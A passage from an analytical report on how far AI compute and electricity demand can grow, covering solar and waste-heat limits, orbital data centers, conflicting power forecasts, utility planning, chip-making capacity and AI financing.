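or about eight months. With India's payback time it would double in under four months, and with Canada's in about a year. More workers or money could not speed this up unless they shortened the payback time. Energy from coal, gas or nuclear plants could speed up the early doublings, but it would matter less and less as solar became most of the supply.

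Real growth would be slower. If six months pass between making a panel and switching it on, doubling takes a year instead of eight months. The fastest rate also leaves no energy for anything else.

| Solar capacity doubles every | Share of output used to make new panels |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 100% |
| 1 year | 69% |
| 17 months | 49% |
| 5 years | 14% |

Binder calculated a doubling time of 17 months for an economy running entirely on today's solar panels. At that pace, about half of the electricity would go into making panels, leaving the other half to run and build everything else.

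### Six doublings to 1% of the sunlight

Sunlight reaches Earth's orbit at 1,361 watts per square meter, the value Turyshev (2026) uses in *Orbital Data Centers* to size satellite solar panels. Over the disc that Earth presents to the Sun, this comes to about 174,000 TW. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect about 30% of it, and Earth absorbs the remaining 120,000 TW or so.

The world uses about 20 TW. Six doublings would raise that to about 1,280 TW, slightly more than one percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs (1,200 TW). Matching all of the absorbed sunlight would take between 12 and 13 doublings.

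| Energy use doubles every | Growth per year | Reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight | Equals all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 2032 | 2039 |
| 5 years | 15% | 2056 | 2089 |
| 30 years | 2.3% | about 2200 | about 2400 |

Errors in the sunlight figure have little effect on these dates. Erdil and Besiroglu used 44,000 TW, about a third as much, which would make each date only one and a half doubling times earlier.

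### Land

A sunny site receives roughly 200 watts of sunlight per square meter, averaged over day and night. If panels convert 20% of that and cover a quarter of the site, leaving space between rows, each square meter of land yields about 10 watts.

At that yield, generating an average of 100 GW would take 10,000 square kilometers, about four-fifths of the land area of Connecticut. Generating an average of 10 TW, half of the world's present energy use, would take a million square kilometers, about the size of Egypt or 0.7% of the world's land. Finding that much land would be physically possible but a serious political problem.

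Generating the 1,200 TW in the table with solar farms would require 120 million square kilometers, or four-fifths of all land. Using more efficient panels and packing them closely together could cut this area severalfold, but solar farms on land would probably run out of room before the sixth doubling.

### Waste heat

Nuclear fusion would need far less land, but it would still produce heat. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it runs a chip, a car or a furnace. Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, so it warms until the outgoing radiation matches the heat coming in.

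Today's 20 TW of energy use adds 0.04 watts of heat per square meter, averaged over the whole planet. At 1,200 TW, waste heat would add 2.4 watts per square meter, more than half of the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Data centers alone are far below that level. The 370 GW that Europe 2031 forecasts for AI in 2031 would add less than a thousandth of a watt per square meter.

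Solar panels are a partial exception, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway. The extra heat depends on how much light the ground reflects, and over dark ground it is small. If desert sand reflects 35% of the light and a panel reflects 10%, the panel adds about 50 watts of heat per square meter while generating 40 watts of electricity.

The best-known calculation of the physical limit on energy growth is in *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post on the blog Do the Math by Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California San Diego. He found that US energy use had grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650, but used 2.3% in his calculation because it gives a convenient tenfold increase each century. In a later version summarized by UC San Diego, which starts from 18 TW, energy use would exceed all the sunlight reaching Earth in about 400 years and the Sun's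 entire output in 1,300. Waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water shortly after the 400-year mark.

If energy use grew tenfold each century, Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in 410 years. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so a surface at 373 kelvin (100°C) radiates about 2.8 times as much as one at today's 288 kelvin. Energy use would have to supply the extra heat, which is 1.8 times the 120,000 TW Earth radiates now, or 12,000 times the current energy use of 18 TW.

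Murphy was extrapolating to show that growth must stop, not predicting that the oceans would boil. A reader objected that growth had already slowed, with US energy use falling below the exponential trend in recent decades, and Murphy discussed this in a follow-up on Do the Math. But slower growth only delays the limit. At 1.9% a year, the world's average since 2000, energy use would match the sunlight Earth absorbs about 80 years later than at 2.3%.

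A stronger objection, from economists, is that output can keep growing after energy use levels off. Noah Smith, an economist who writes Noahpinion, criticized Murphy for arguing that economic growth will soon stop or reverse. Murphy had discussed growth without extra energy in Resilience's *Galactic scale energy Part 2* (2011). He doubted it could last, because energy would become an ever smaller share of the economy and eventually almost free, even though nobody can do without it.

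The economists' reply is persuasive at 2.3% growth, because people would have centuries to shift toward goods and services that need little energy. It is much weaker against an industrial explosion, which consists of physical production. At 30% growth and constant energy per unit of output, energy use would reach 1,200 TW in about 16 years and equal all the sunlight Earth absorbs in 33. Waste heat would leave room for the first few doublings of energy use on Earth, but not for a dozen.

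### Data centers in orbit

Computing on satellites could avoid the limits on land use and most of the waste heat added to Earth. In a sun-synchronous orbit that follows the line between day and night, satellites are in sunlight almost all the time and receive nearly seven times as much sunlight per square meter as a sunny site on the ground. They need no grid connection, and they radiate their heat into space. Some of that heat would still reach Earth, which fills about 30% of the sky at an altitude of 600 km.

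So far, companies have flown only a few chips. The startup Starcloud put an Nvidia H100 into orbit in November 2025, according to Stewart (2026), who campaigns against SpaceX's plans. Google launched four of its own AI chips on October 1, 2026, on a satellite with about 1 kW of solar power. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the chips run for only 15 minutes at a time because of the heat. By the end of the month the satellite had answered its first query, which *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) called a first for a chip of that class. Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the connection between them. The Chinese company Adaspace is pursuing a similar idea, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026).

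SpaceX's plans are many orders of magnitude larger. On January 30, 2026, it applied to launch up to a million data center satellites, according to a notice from the US communications regulator (FCC, 2026). The FCC approved the system, called Starmind, on November 25. The first satellite is due by November 2033 and all million by 2040, according to Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026). Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) reports that SpaceX's first design is a 150 kW satellite. A million of them would total 150 GW. Elon Musk wants to add 100 GW of computing in orbit every year and eventually 1,000 GW. At 100 GW a year, SpaceX would use up its license in 18 months with 150 kW satellites.

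### Cooling without air

Cooling chips in orbit is difficult even though space is cold. A vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can shed heat only by giving off infrared radiation. Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates that a radiator at 350 kelvin (77°C) sheds about 650 watts per square meter, so a megawatt of heat would need about 1,500 square meters. Radiators in orbit also absorb heat from the Sun and Earth, and a satellite uses power for more than its chips, so his main case needs 2,500 square meters of radiator per megawatt of computing, along with about 5,600 square meters of solar panels.

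Raising the radiator's temperature to 385 kelvin cuts the area it needs by about a third, provided the chips can tolerate the extra heat.

SpaceX's design looks feasible by these figures. At 150 kW, it would need about 850 square meters of panels and 375 square meters of radiator. TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026) gives the satellite's dimensions as 20 by 70 meters, which is 1,400 square meters if the satellite fills that rectangle.

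Radiators are heavy, so *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes saving weight by spreading the chips thinly between the solar cells and the radiator. A rough calculation supports the idea. A flat panel that faces the Sun and radiates equally well from both sides settles at about 58°C, including the heat from any chips running on the panel's own electricity.

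### Launch cost per kilowatt

The cost of launching a kilowatt into orbit depends on the launch price per kilogram and the mass per kilowatt. Musk assumes 10 kg per kilowatt. Figures for recent Starlink communications satellites in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) work out to 20 kg per kilowatt of solar power, and Turyshev estimates 34–59 kg once everything is included. SpaceX's next rocket, Starship, may lower the launch price to $200 per kilogram. Turyshev's comparison implies a price of about $3,400 per kilogram for the current Falcon 9.

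| Launch price | 10 kg per kW | 20 kg per kW | 40 kg per kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 per kg | $2,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| $3,400 per kg | $34,000 | $68,000 | $136,000 |

Turyshev estimates that buildings, power equipment and cooling for data centers on the ground cost $10,000–40,000 per kilowatt, not counting servers. To match that, a satellite weighing 40 kg per kilowatt would have to be built and launched for $250–1,000 per kilogram. Falcon 9's launch price alone is several times higher than that.

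Free sunlight does not make up the difference. By van Berkel's figures, energy for a data center on the ground costs about $600 per kilowatt per year, or $3,000 over a satellite's typical life of five years. That would cover the launch only in the cheapest case in the table. The satellite's panels and radiators also burn up with its chips, whereas a building on the ground can house several generations of chips.

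Google researchers Agüera y Arcas, Beals, Biggs and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, they estimate that orbital power could cost about as much as power on the ground if launch prices fell to $200 per kilogram. At $300 per kilogram, which they think possible by the mid-2030s, they estimate a cost of about $1,200 per kilowatt per year. That matches the cost of launching 20 kg per kilowatt, spread over five years, so it appears to leave out the cost of building the satellites.

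### Objections to large constellations

The number of launches is the most immediate obstacle. Even at Musk's figure of 10 kg per kilowatt, putting 100 GW into orbit each year would mean lifting a million tonnes, or about 5,000 Starship launches carrying 200 tonnes each. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, counts about 145 launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared, and Starship has reached orbit only twice. Those 145 launches could carry 0.7–2.9 GW a year, depending on whether the hardware weighs 40 or 10 kg per kilowatt. If the hardware lasts five years, the total in orbit would level off at roughly 4–15 GW.

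Canales expects a pilot fleet at most and reports four independent cost models in which orbital computing costs about 1.5 to more than 3 times as much as computing on the ground. He used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the license. But SpaceX itself has warned investors that the plan may never be commercially viable, according to Satellite Today (2026).

Communication between satellites limits computing in orbit. Van Berkel compares 8,000 satellites with a 1 GW data center on the ground and finds that training a leading model in orbit would cost at least 100 times as much, because current laser links are too slow for the satellites to keep combining their results. Links 100 times faster would help a lot, but he still doubts that training in orbit could compete within ten years. He considers inference promising if each satellite can run a model on its own.

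Turyshev seems to reach the opposite conclusion, favoring long training runs over interactive services, because he considers the data capacity of the links to the ground. Text needs very little of that capacity. At Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 watt-hours per chatbot reply, a 10-kilobyte exchange requires less than 0.02 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour, while Turyshev's limit for a 100 kW satellite is 148. Chatbots would therefore fit easily within the limit, but work that moves large files to and from Earth might not.

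Old satellites would also pollute the upper atmosphere as they burn up. Van Berkel cites a US government simulation in which 10,000 tonnes of satellites burn up each year, leaving aluminum oxide particles that change temperatures there by about 1.5°C. Musk's plan would eventually burn up at least 100 times that mass every year. The FCC approved Starmind without an environmental review. Canales notes that the agency accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding space debris only below 600 km, while nearly all of the satellites would fly higher.

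### Would orbital power count in national forecasts?

Present methods of projecting electricity demand would almost certainly not count the power that data centers use in orbit. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) lists as an advantage that satellites use solar power where they generate it, with no new power plants or transmission lines on Earth. That electricity would not appear in the EIA's figures or in grid operators' lists of connection requests, but the electricity used by the factories that build the satellites and the ground stations that communicate with them would.

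Epoch AI's estimate, by contrast, is based on chip sales and includes chips wherever their owners install them, so anyone converting its total into demand on the ground would have to subtract those in orbit. The correction would be small at first, since even 2.9 GW a year is less than a fifth of what BloombergNEF expects developers to add in the United States alone. If SpaceX ever reached 100 GW a year, AI's total electricity use could rise steeply while national forecasts showed little of the increase.

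## Why the two methods give different answers

Counting chips and counting grid connections give different answers on the ground as well as in orbit. Most comparisons use figures from different organizations, so they mix differences in method with differences in data and dates. In July 2026, BloombergNEF applied both methods to the same country.

### BloombergNEF's two answers

BloombergNEF bases its main forecast on announced projects. For a second scenario, it used an outlook for AI chip sales from Bloomberg Intelligence, another Bloomberg research group, to estimate how much data center capacity the chips would need if nothing else limited construction. The estimate was up to 325 GW added worldwide between 2023 and 2033, including 207 GW in the United States. The US figure is 63 GW higher than in the main forecast. Utility Dive reports that the gap is already 42 GW in 2030. BloombergNEF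 attributes the difference to energy constraints and treats the chip scenario as an upper bound.

Subtracting the 63 GW gap from the chip scenario's 207 GW leaves 144 GW for the main forecast. A straight line between the forecast's figures for 2030 and 2035 gives about 164 GW in 2033, so the 144 GW probably counts only capacity added since 2023. BloombergNEF notes that the real gap is larger because the chip scenario covers only AI servers, while the forecast covers all data centers. If AI accounts for half of the 164 GW, the forecast includes about 82 GW of AI, and the gap is about 125 GW.

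BloombergNEF lists four ways the gap could close.

Companies could free up power for new chips by replacing old ones sooner, but old chips are a small part of the total. Scrapping every chip sold by the end of 2025 would close less than a third of the gap. Epoch AI estimates 30 GW for those chips, and about 19 GW of that would be in the United States at the 64% US share in BloombergNEF's scenario. Replacement would do more to increase computing than to close the gap. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, a chip five years newer does over five times as much work with the same electricity.

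More of the chips could go abroad. For the United States to need only 144 GW, its share would have to fall from 64% to 44%, close to its current 45% share of the electricity used by all data centers. World demand would not change, so other countries would have to add 181 GW instead of 118 GW.

Customers could also buy fewer chips. If the US share stayed at 64%, worldwide sales would have to be 30% lower, at 226 GW. A power shortage could cause this, since a company that can't find electricity for its chips has little reason to order them.

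Finally, developers could build faster than they ever have. Adding another 63 GW from 2027 to 2033 would take 9 GW a year, on top of the roughly 15 GW a year in the main forecast. BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in one year, though Tom's Hardware gives the record as 7.1 GW. Ten years at 10 GW would add 100 GW to the 47 GW in place at the end of 2025. The other 48 GW or so in the main forecast would have to run on gas plants built at the data centers. Meeting the chip scenario by 2033 would take about 100 GW of these plants. Developers have announced 124 GW, but BloombergNEF could assign opening dates to only 69 GW (56%).

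Only faster construction would raise US capacity above the main forecast. The other three changes would lower the capacity needed for US chips to that forecast.

### What drives demand and what limits it

People who extrapolate compute treat AI progress as the cause of demand. Better models bring in revenue, companies spend it on chips, and the chips need power. Energy forecasters start with customers who want power at a particular place. They have to judge which projects are real, when they will start, how quickly they will reach full load and whether they can cut back when power is short, none of which can be worked out from a compute trend. But a list of projects doesn't show whether AI will still be worth paying for in 2033. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that the forces behind AI demand, such as new models, competition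 between developers and chip shortages, lie mostly outside traditional load forecasting.

The methods also differ on supply. Ostrovsky argues that supply will probably follow demand, because power costs little compared with chips, and a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. Ostrovsky writes that US AI data centers could need 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues.

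DNV's model caps growth instead. Özgün, McConnell and colleagues, in *Feeding the Machine*, explain that it compares the data centers companies want with the power and chips available. The fraction that companies can build is the smaller of

power available ÷ power required and chips available ÷ chips required.

Suppose developers want 20 GW of new data centers, the grid can supply 15 GW and there are enough chips for 18 GW. They can then build 15 GW, or 75% of what they want. As data centers use more electricity, the strain on the grid leads to more investment, which raises the grid's limit after a delay. In the main version of the model, the grid can add up to 15 GW a year, and this limit does not hold back growth. When Özgün and colleagues cut the available power to a half or a quarter, AI falls behind from the 2030s.

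Each assumption suits a different length of time. Xie and colleagues report that a data center can often be built within 12 to 24 months, while power plants and transmission lines usually take three to seven years. Supply is therefore nearly fixed over a year or two, but over ten years high prices have time to bring in new supply, which makes Ostrovsky's argument much stronger.

### Growth after 2030

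DNV is among the most cautious forecasters, but it projects near-term growth as fast as EPRI's. Axios' *AI power demand to grow tenfold by 2030, new report says* (2025) reports that DNV expected AI data centers to need up to ten times as much power within five years. EPRI also projects a tenfold rise for the United States. But DNV puts AI at only 3% of world electricity in 2040, so nearly all of the growth it projects comes early.

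DNV must also have started from a low estimate of AI's electricity use in 2025. Its 3% share is about 1,160 TWh, and a tenfold rise can stay below that only if AI used less than 116 TWh in 2025. According to IEA data published by Our World in Data, AI-focused data centers used 155 TWh that year and are projected to use 465 TWh in 2030, a threefold rise from a higher base.

*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) projects further into the future, using GCAM, a model that links energy and the economy. In its baseline, US AI data centers use about 420 TWh in 2030, about as much as EPRI's 50 GW would use at full load. Demand then takes 20 years to double, reaching 830 TWh in 2050, or roughly 10% of US electricity, whereas on EPRI's trend it doubles every year and a half.

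Both curves rest on a judgment about whether the causes of recent growth will last, which depends largely on how much AI changes the economy. If AI raises economic growth, the extra income can pay for more chips. Ostrovsky cites Epoch AI modeling in which transformative growth keeps demand for compute and power rising well after 2030.

DNV's model also has feedback, but on a smaller scale. Revenue from data centers pays for more data centers, and cheaper computing attracts more users. Population and internet access, which help determine the size of the market, are set outside the model. DNV's *About the Energy Transition Outlook* lists "continued development of proven technology, not uncertain breakthroughs" among the forecast's guiding principles. DNV therefore leaves out transformative AI by design, so its low figure for 2040 is not evidence that transformative AI is unlikely.

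### Stories, best estimates and ranges

Aschenbrenner told a single story, with dates, in which each development makes the next one possible. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, considers this the new part of the essay, since a close reader of industry research could have worked out most of the individual predictions. The story shows how chips, money and power depend on one another, but it is less likely to come true than any one of its parts. If five independent things must all happen and each has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 33%.

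DNV publishes one best estimate and no scenarios, whereas EPRI gives a range. A single estimate is easier to use, but it can hide how much forecasters disagree, even when they use similar methods. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) projects that data centers worldwide will use 2,354 TWh in 2035, about twice the IEA's central figure of 1,200 TWh. BloombergNEF's analysts told Utility Dive that published estimates of US data center capacity in 2030 span a range of about 100 GW.

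The forecasters also face different consequences if they are wrong. Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund that stands to profit if AI grows as he expects, and Dubach describes the fund as a hedge against Aschenbrenner's own forecast. He has a strong incentive to be right, and also an incentive to persuade other investors. When a grid operator's forecast is wrong, its customers bear most of the consequences, through blackouts or higher bills.

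Research groups mostly risk their reputations and can easily revise a forecast. BloombergNEF raised its 2035 forecast for US data centers from about 78 GW to 194 GW in 15 months. A utility that had ordered power plants to match the first forecast could not have revised its plans so easily.

### Three paths to 2035

The effect of the growth curve is clearest when projections start from the same capacity. The United States had roughly 20 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025, if 64% of the world's AI chips are there.

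On the first path, capacity grows tenfold every five years. On the second, it grows at the same rate until 2030 and then by 74 GW a year, the amount added in 2030. The third path follows announced projects, limited by connection rates. On this path, the grid connects 10 GW of data centers a year, on-site gas plants supply another 48 GW over the decade, and AI gets half of the total.

The last column uses a different starting point. EPRI put US AI capacity at 5 GW at the start of 2025, which would grow to about 8 GW by the end of the year at its growth rate.

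| US AI capacity | 2030, from 20 GW | 2035, from 20 GW | 2035, from 8 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every five years | 200 GW | 2,000 GW | 800 GW |
| Tenfold to 2030, then linear | 200 GW | 570 GW | 230 GW |
| Announced projects, limited by connections | 57 GW | 94 GW | 82 GW |

The 2,000 GW figure is an extrapolation, not a forecast anyone has made. At 70% load, it would use almost three times as much electricity in a year as US power plants generated in 2025.

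When all paths start from 20 GW, the highest is 3.5 times the lowest in 2030 and 21 times the lowest in 2035. Replacing the exponential curve with a straight line after 2030 cuts the 2035 gap by a factor of 3.5. The remaining factor of six comes from differences in how fast capacity grows before 2030 and how steep the straight line is afterwards.

Different definitions can also produce large gaps. The two starting points differ by a factor of 2.5, partly because Epoch AI counts chips at full rated power as soon as they are delivered, while EPRI worked from estimates of electricity use. Counting all data centers instead of AI alone raises the last path from 94 GW to 195 GW, a factor of 2.1. Reporting capacity instead of average use multiplies the figure by about 1.7 at the 58% load factor of today's US data centers.

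These differences multiply, so two people who expected the same future could publish projections that differ by a factor of about nine, though in practice the differences rarely all push the estimates in the same direction. Mismatched definitions can matter more than the choice of growth curve for 2030, but the curve matters more by 2035.

### Planning for demand that may never arrive

A planner can prepare for the highest of these paths without building for it. Planners face deep uncertainty, meaning that experts can't agree even on the odds. Xie and colleagues say the main difficulty is the order of decisions, because utilities have to make irreversible investments while information is still coming in.

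Planning for the average can be a mistake when projects share the same risks. Suppose developers propose twenty data centers of 500 MW, each with a 50% chance of completion. The expected total is 5 GW. If each project depends on its own permits and tenants, the total will nearly always be between 3 and 7 GW, so 5 GW is a sensible figure to plan for. If they all depend on whether AI keeps earning money, developers will build either nearly all of them or hardly any, and a total near 5 GW is very unlikely. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) therefore favors forecasts that represent shared risks as well as those of individual projects. It also recommends separate forecasts for demand that must be met at all times and demand from computing that operators can pause or reduce.

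A utility can prepare by buying options, which are small commitments now that let it build faster later. It can acquire land, obtain permits, reserve turbines or leave space in a substation for more transformers. Suppose a high-demand scenario would require an extra $10 billion of plants and lines, and each year of delay would cost the region $2 billion. The equipment arrives five years late if the utility waits, but only two years late if it spends $300 million on preparation now.

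| Plan | Cost if demand stays moderate | Cost if demand is high |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | $20 billion |
| Prepare now, build if needed | $0.3 billion | $14.3 billion |
| Build everything now | $10 billion | $10 billion |

If *p* is the probability of high demand, the expected costs in billions of dollars are 20*p* for waiting, 0.3 + 14*p* for preparing and 10 for building now. Preparing has the lowest expected cost if *p* is between 5% and 69%. These costs are invented, but whenever preparing is cheap compared with building, a planner needs only a rough estimate of *p* to choose a plan.

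Xie and colleagues describe how preparation cut the time until a site first received power from 5–8 years to 12–18 months in a simulated Texas grid. The planner screened sites in advance, and data centers could connect sooner by agreeing to pause or shift some of their work. Customers can also take on the financial risk. Meta has agreed to cover the costs of three gas units, totaling about 2.26 GW, that will serve its Hyperion campus in Louisiana.

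Staged investment divides a large commitment into several decisions. A utility might build one of four planned gas units and decide on the next after a year of new data. This is harder to model than a single decision because the number of possible histories grows with each review. If demand can rise, hold steady or fall before each annual review, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible histories by the tenth, so planners have to simplify. They also can't rerun a very large model every time a developer changes its plans.

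For staging to work, the utility should decide in advance what evidence will trigger the next stage. Signed contracts and deposits are better triggers than requests. When Ohio Power introduced a tariff requiring financial commitments from large loads, its pipeline fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW, according to BloombergNEF.

Chip sales and national construction data can provide earlier warning. To reach the 207 GW in BloombergNEF's chip scenario, the United States would have to add nearly 24 GW of AI capacity a year from 2026 to 2033. The main forecast has all data centers adding about 15 GW a year. If additions stayed well above 15 GW a year, utilities would have good reason to start using their options.

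The trigger must come early enough for a utility to act on it. To meet demand in 2033, a utility whose projects take seven years would have had to commit in 2026, when the two scenarios had barely begun to diverge. If preparation cuts the lead time to three years, the utility can wait until 2030, when BloombergNEF's scenarios are 42 GW apart and it should be much clearer which one the country is following.

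## Whether chips and money can sustain compute growth into the 2030s

The high projections assume that the power needed by the world's AI chips will keep growing by a factor of about 1.8 or more each year. That can happen only if factories can make the chips and someone is willing to pay for them.

### How many chips the lithography machines can make

A chip factory builds circuits in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. It draws the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which projects a pattern of light onto the wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, which cost $300–400 million each.

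The founder of SemiAnalysis, Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, estimated how many machines a gigawatt of AI needs. With Nvidia's Rubin chips, 1 GW takes about 55,000 wafers of the most advanced processors, and each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times. That makes 1.1 million passes, and memory and other chips bring the total to about 2 million. A machine processes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so in a year it can make

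75 × 8,760 × 0.9 = 591,000 passes.

Two million passes would therefore occupy 3.4 machines for a year, which Patel rounds to 3.5.

Factories already have 250–300 EUV lithography machines. ASML makes about 70 a year, and Patel expects slightly over 100 a year by 2030, for a total of about 700. Those 700 could supply 200 GW of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. Europe 2031 assumes the same number of machines in 2031 and estimates that they could in theory produce 780–870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards. If half of their capacity went to phones, PCs and other products, the total would be 390–430 GW. That is still more than the roughly 340 GW of new chips that Europe 2031's forecast requires.

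The table starts from 30 GW at the end of 2025 and assumes ASML's yearly deliveries rise from 70 machines in 2026 to 100 in 2030.

| Year | New AI power if the total grows 1.8 times a year | Limit if all EUV capacity makes AI chips | Limit if half does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 24 GW | 89 GW | 44 GW |
| 2027 | 43 GW | 110 GW | 55 GW |
| 2028 | 78 GW | 134 GW | 67 GW |
| 2029 | 140 GW | 161 GW | 80 GW |
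| 2030 | 252 GW | 189 GW | 94 GW |

On these numbers, AI would need more than half of the world's EUV capacity in 2028 and more than all of it in 2030.

Patel's interviewer objected that companies had got around earlier bottlenecks, for example by installing gas turbines when they could not get grid power. Patel replied that power equipment and data centers are much simpler to make than chips. ASML's supply chain includes more than 10,000 companies. One of them, Carl Zeiss, makes its mirrors, and he thinks fewer than a thousand people there work on them. Money is not the obstacle, since $1.2 billion of EUV machines supports a data center worth $50 billion. But the suppliers have been through booms and busts, and most of them do not expect as much demand as AI companies describe.

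The ceiling could still be higher. Patel's calculation leaves out improvements in EUV machines, whose capability has more than doubled since the early models. If each machine worked 50% faster by 2030, that year's limit would rise to about 280 GW, enough for 1.8-fold growth in 2030 but not in 2031. Companies could also make AI chips on older production lines that do not need EUV. Patel thinks this could happen if compute became valuable enough, but doubts it would happen on a large scale, because AI models run on many chips at once and sending data between them takes time and power. Chips made this way use more electricity per calculation, so a shortage of EUV machines could make AI less energy-efficient.

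Memory may run short sooner. A gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 170,000 memory wafers, three times the number of advanced processor wafers. High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor, is becoming a binding constraint, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). It is made from DRAM, and two Korean companies make about 70% of the world's DRAM supply. Packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, held up production a few years ago but is easier to expand.

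### What 100 gigawatts costs

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the cost of a data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes loans of $34.5 billion for just over 1 GW of Google chips that Anthropic will lease, and $15.2 billion for data centers with 1.43 GW of IT power. Per gigawatt, the two loan amounts add up to about $45 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the cost can be as high as $50 billion per gigawatt, according to The Information.

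At these prices, 100 GW of facility power would cost about $3 trillion, and 100 GW of IT power $4.4–5 trillion. US output is about $30 trillion a year, so $3 trillion would be a tenth of one year's output, or 2% a year if spread over five years. It also equals almost four years of capital spending by the largest cloud companies at their 2026 rate, which Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts at $777 billion.

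There are several estimates of how much of the economy AI investment already takes up, and they measure different things.

- Investment within the United States in AI data centers, hardware and networking was 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. To get this figure, Epoch AI counted only the spending on computers that exceeded the earlier trend, then added data center construction and networking equipment.
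- Capital spending by five cloud companies equaled about 2% of US GDP in the same quarter, according to Klein (2026), in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*. This includes spending abroad and on things other than AI.
- Worldwide AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026, equal to 3% of US GDP but less than 1% of world output, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

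### What the data centers have to earn

Owning and running 1 GW of IT power costs about $8.5 billion a year, according to a model by Epoch AI that includes a normal return for investors. Electricity accounts for only about $0.6 billion of that. 100 GW of IT power would have to bring in about $850 billion a year to cover its costs.

The annual cost per gigawatt depends heavily on how long chips stay useful. If they last three years, it rises to $13 billion, and if they last seven, it falls to $7 billion. The investor Michael Burry has argued for three years or less, because new chips are so much better that nobody will pay much for old ones. So far, companies are still paying well for old chips. Patel reports that AI companies have agreed to rent two-year-old H100s for up to $2.40 an hour, when owning and running one costs about $1.40. But old chips are valuable partly because new ones are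 scarce, so Burry could still be right if supply catches up.

AI developers' revenue also has to cover staff and other costs. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about 1.7 times what it spent on computing. At the same ratio across the industry, 100 GW would require about $1.4 trillion a year from customers. Some of that would come from businesses such as advertising, where AI improves an existing product and customers do not pay separately for the AI.

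### Anthropic's commitments and the industry's debt

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier, but quarterly growth slowed to 47% from 144% in the previous quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company blamed its $567 million operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Price cuts and discounts also reduced its revenue by about $600 million.

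Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, and expects to pay another $150–175 billion for compute outside that total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Earning $895 billion in revenue would take 13 years at the company's third-quarter rate, or two years if revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter. The commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing rapidly for some time, though Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

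The cloud companies that build most of the data centers are much richer, but their capital spending is catching up with the cash their operations generate. Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown by about 70% a year since 2023, while operating cash flow has grown by 23%. On those trends, spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had $1.2 billion left after capital spending in the year to March, down from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026). The companies are still profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of a chip over its working life, but they have to raise money elsewhere to keep increasing investment. FactSet (2026) reports that they are turning to debt, new shares and leases.

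Epoch AI thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the project funded by the loans above. The chipmaker Broadcom, which benefits from the sale of the Google chips, agreed to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest rather than the 5.75% charged on most of the protected debt. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 GW this way by 2028.

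These guarantees make loans easier to get, but they concentrate the risk. If AI revenue falls short, Broadcom will lose sales and owe money to lenders at the same time. Google has taken on a similar risk by promising to cover part of the lenders' losses if rent on the data centers goes unpaid. Lenders have been willing to lend so far, but they have not yet been through a year of disappointing AI revenue.

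### The leading labs' share of compute

OpenAI and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the world's. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Their compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold, so their share was rising by a third each year. At that rate, a 20% share would reach about 80% within five years. If the world's compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's more recent estimate for chip sales, their share would reach that level in three years.

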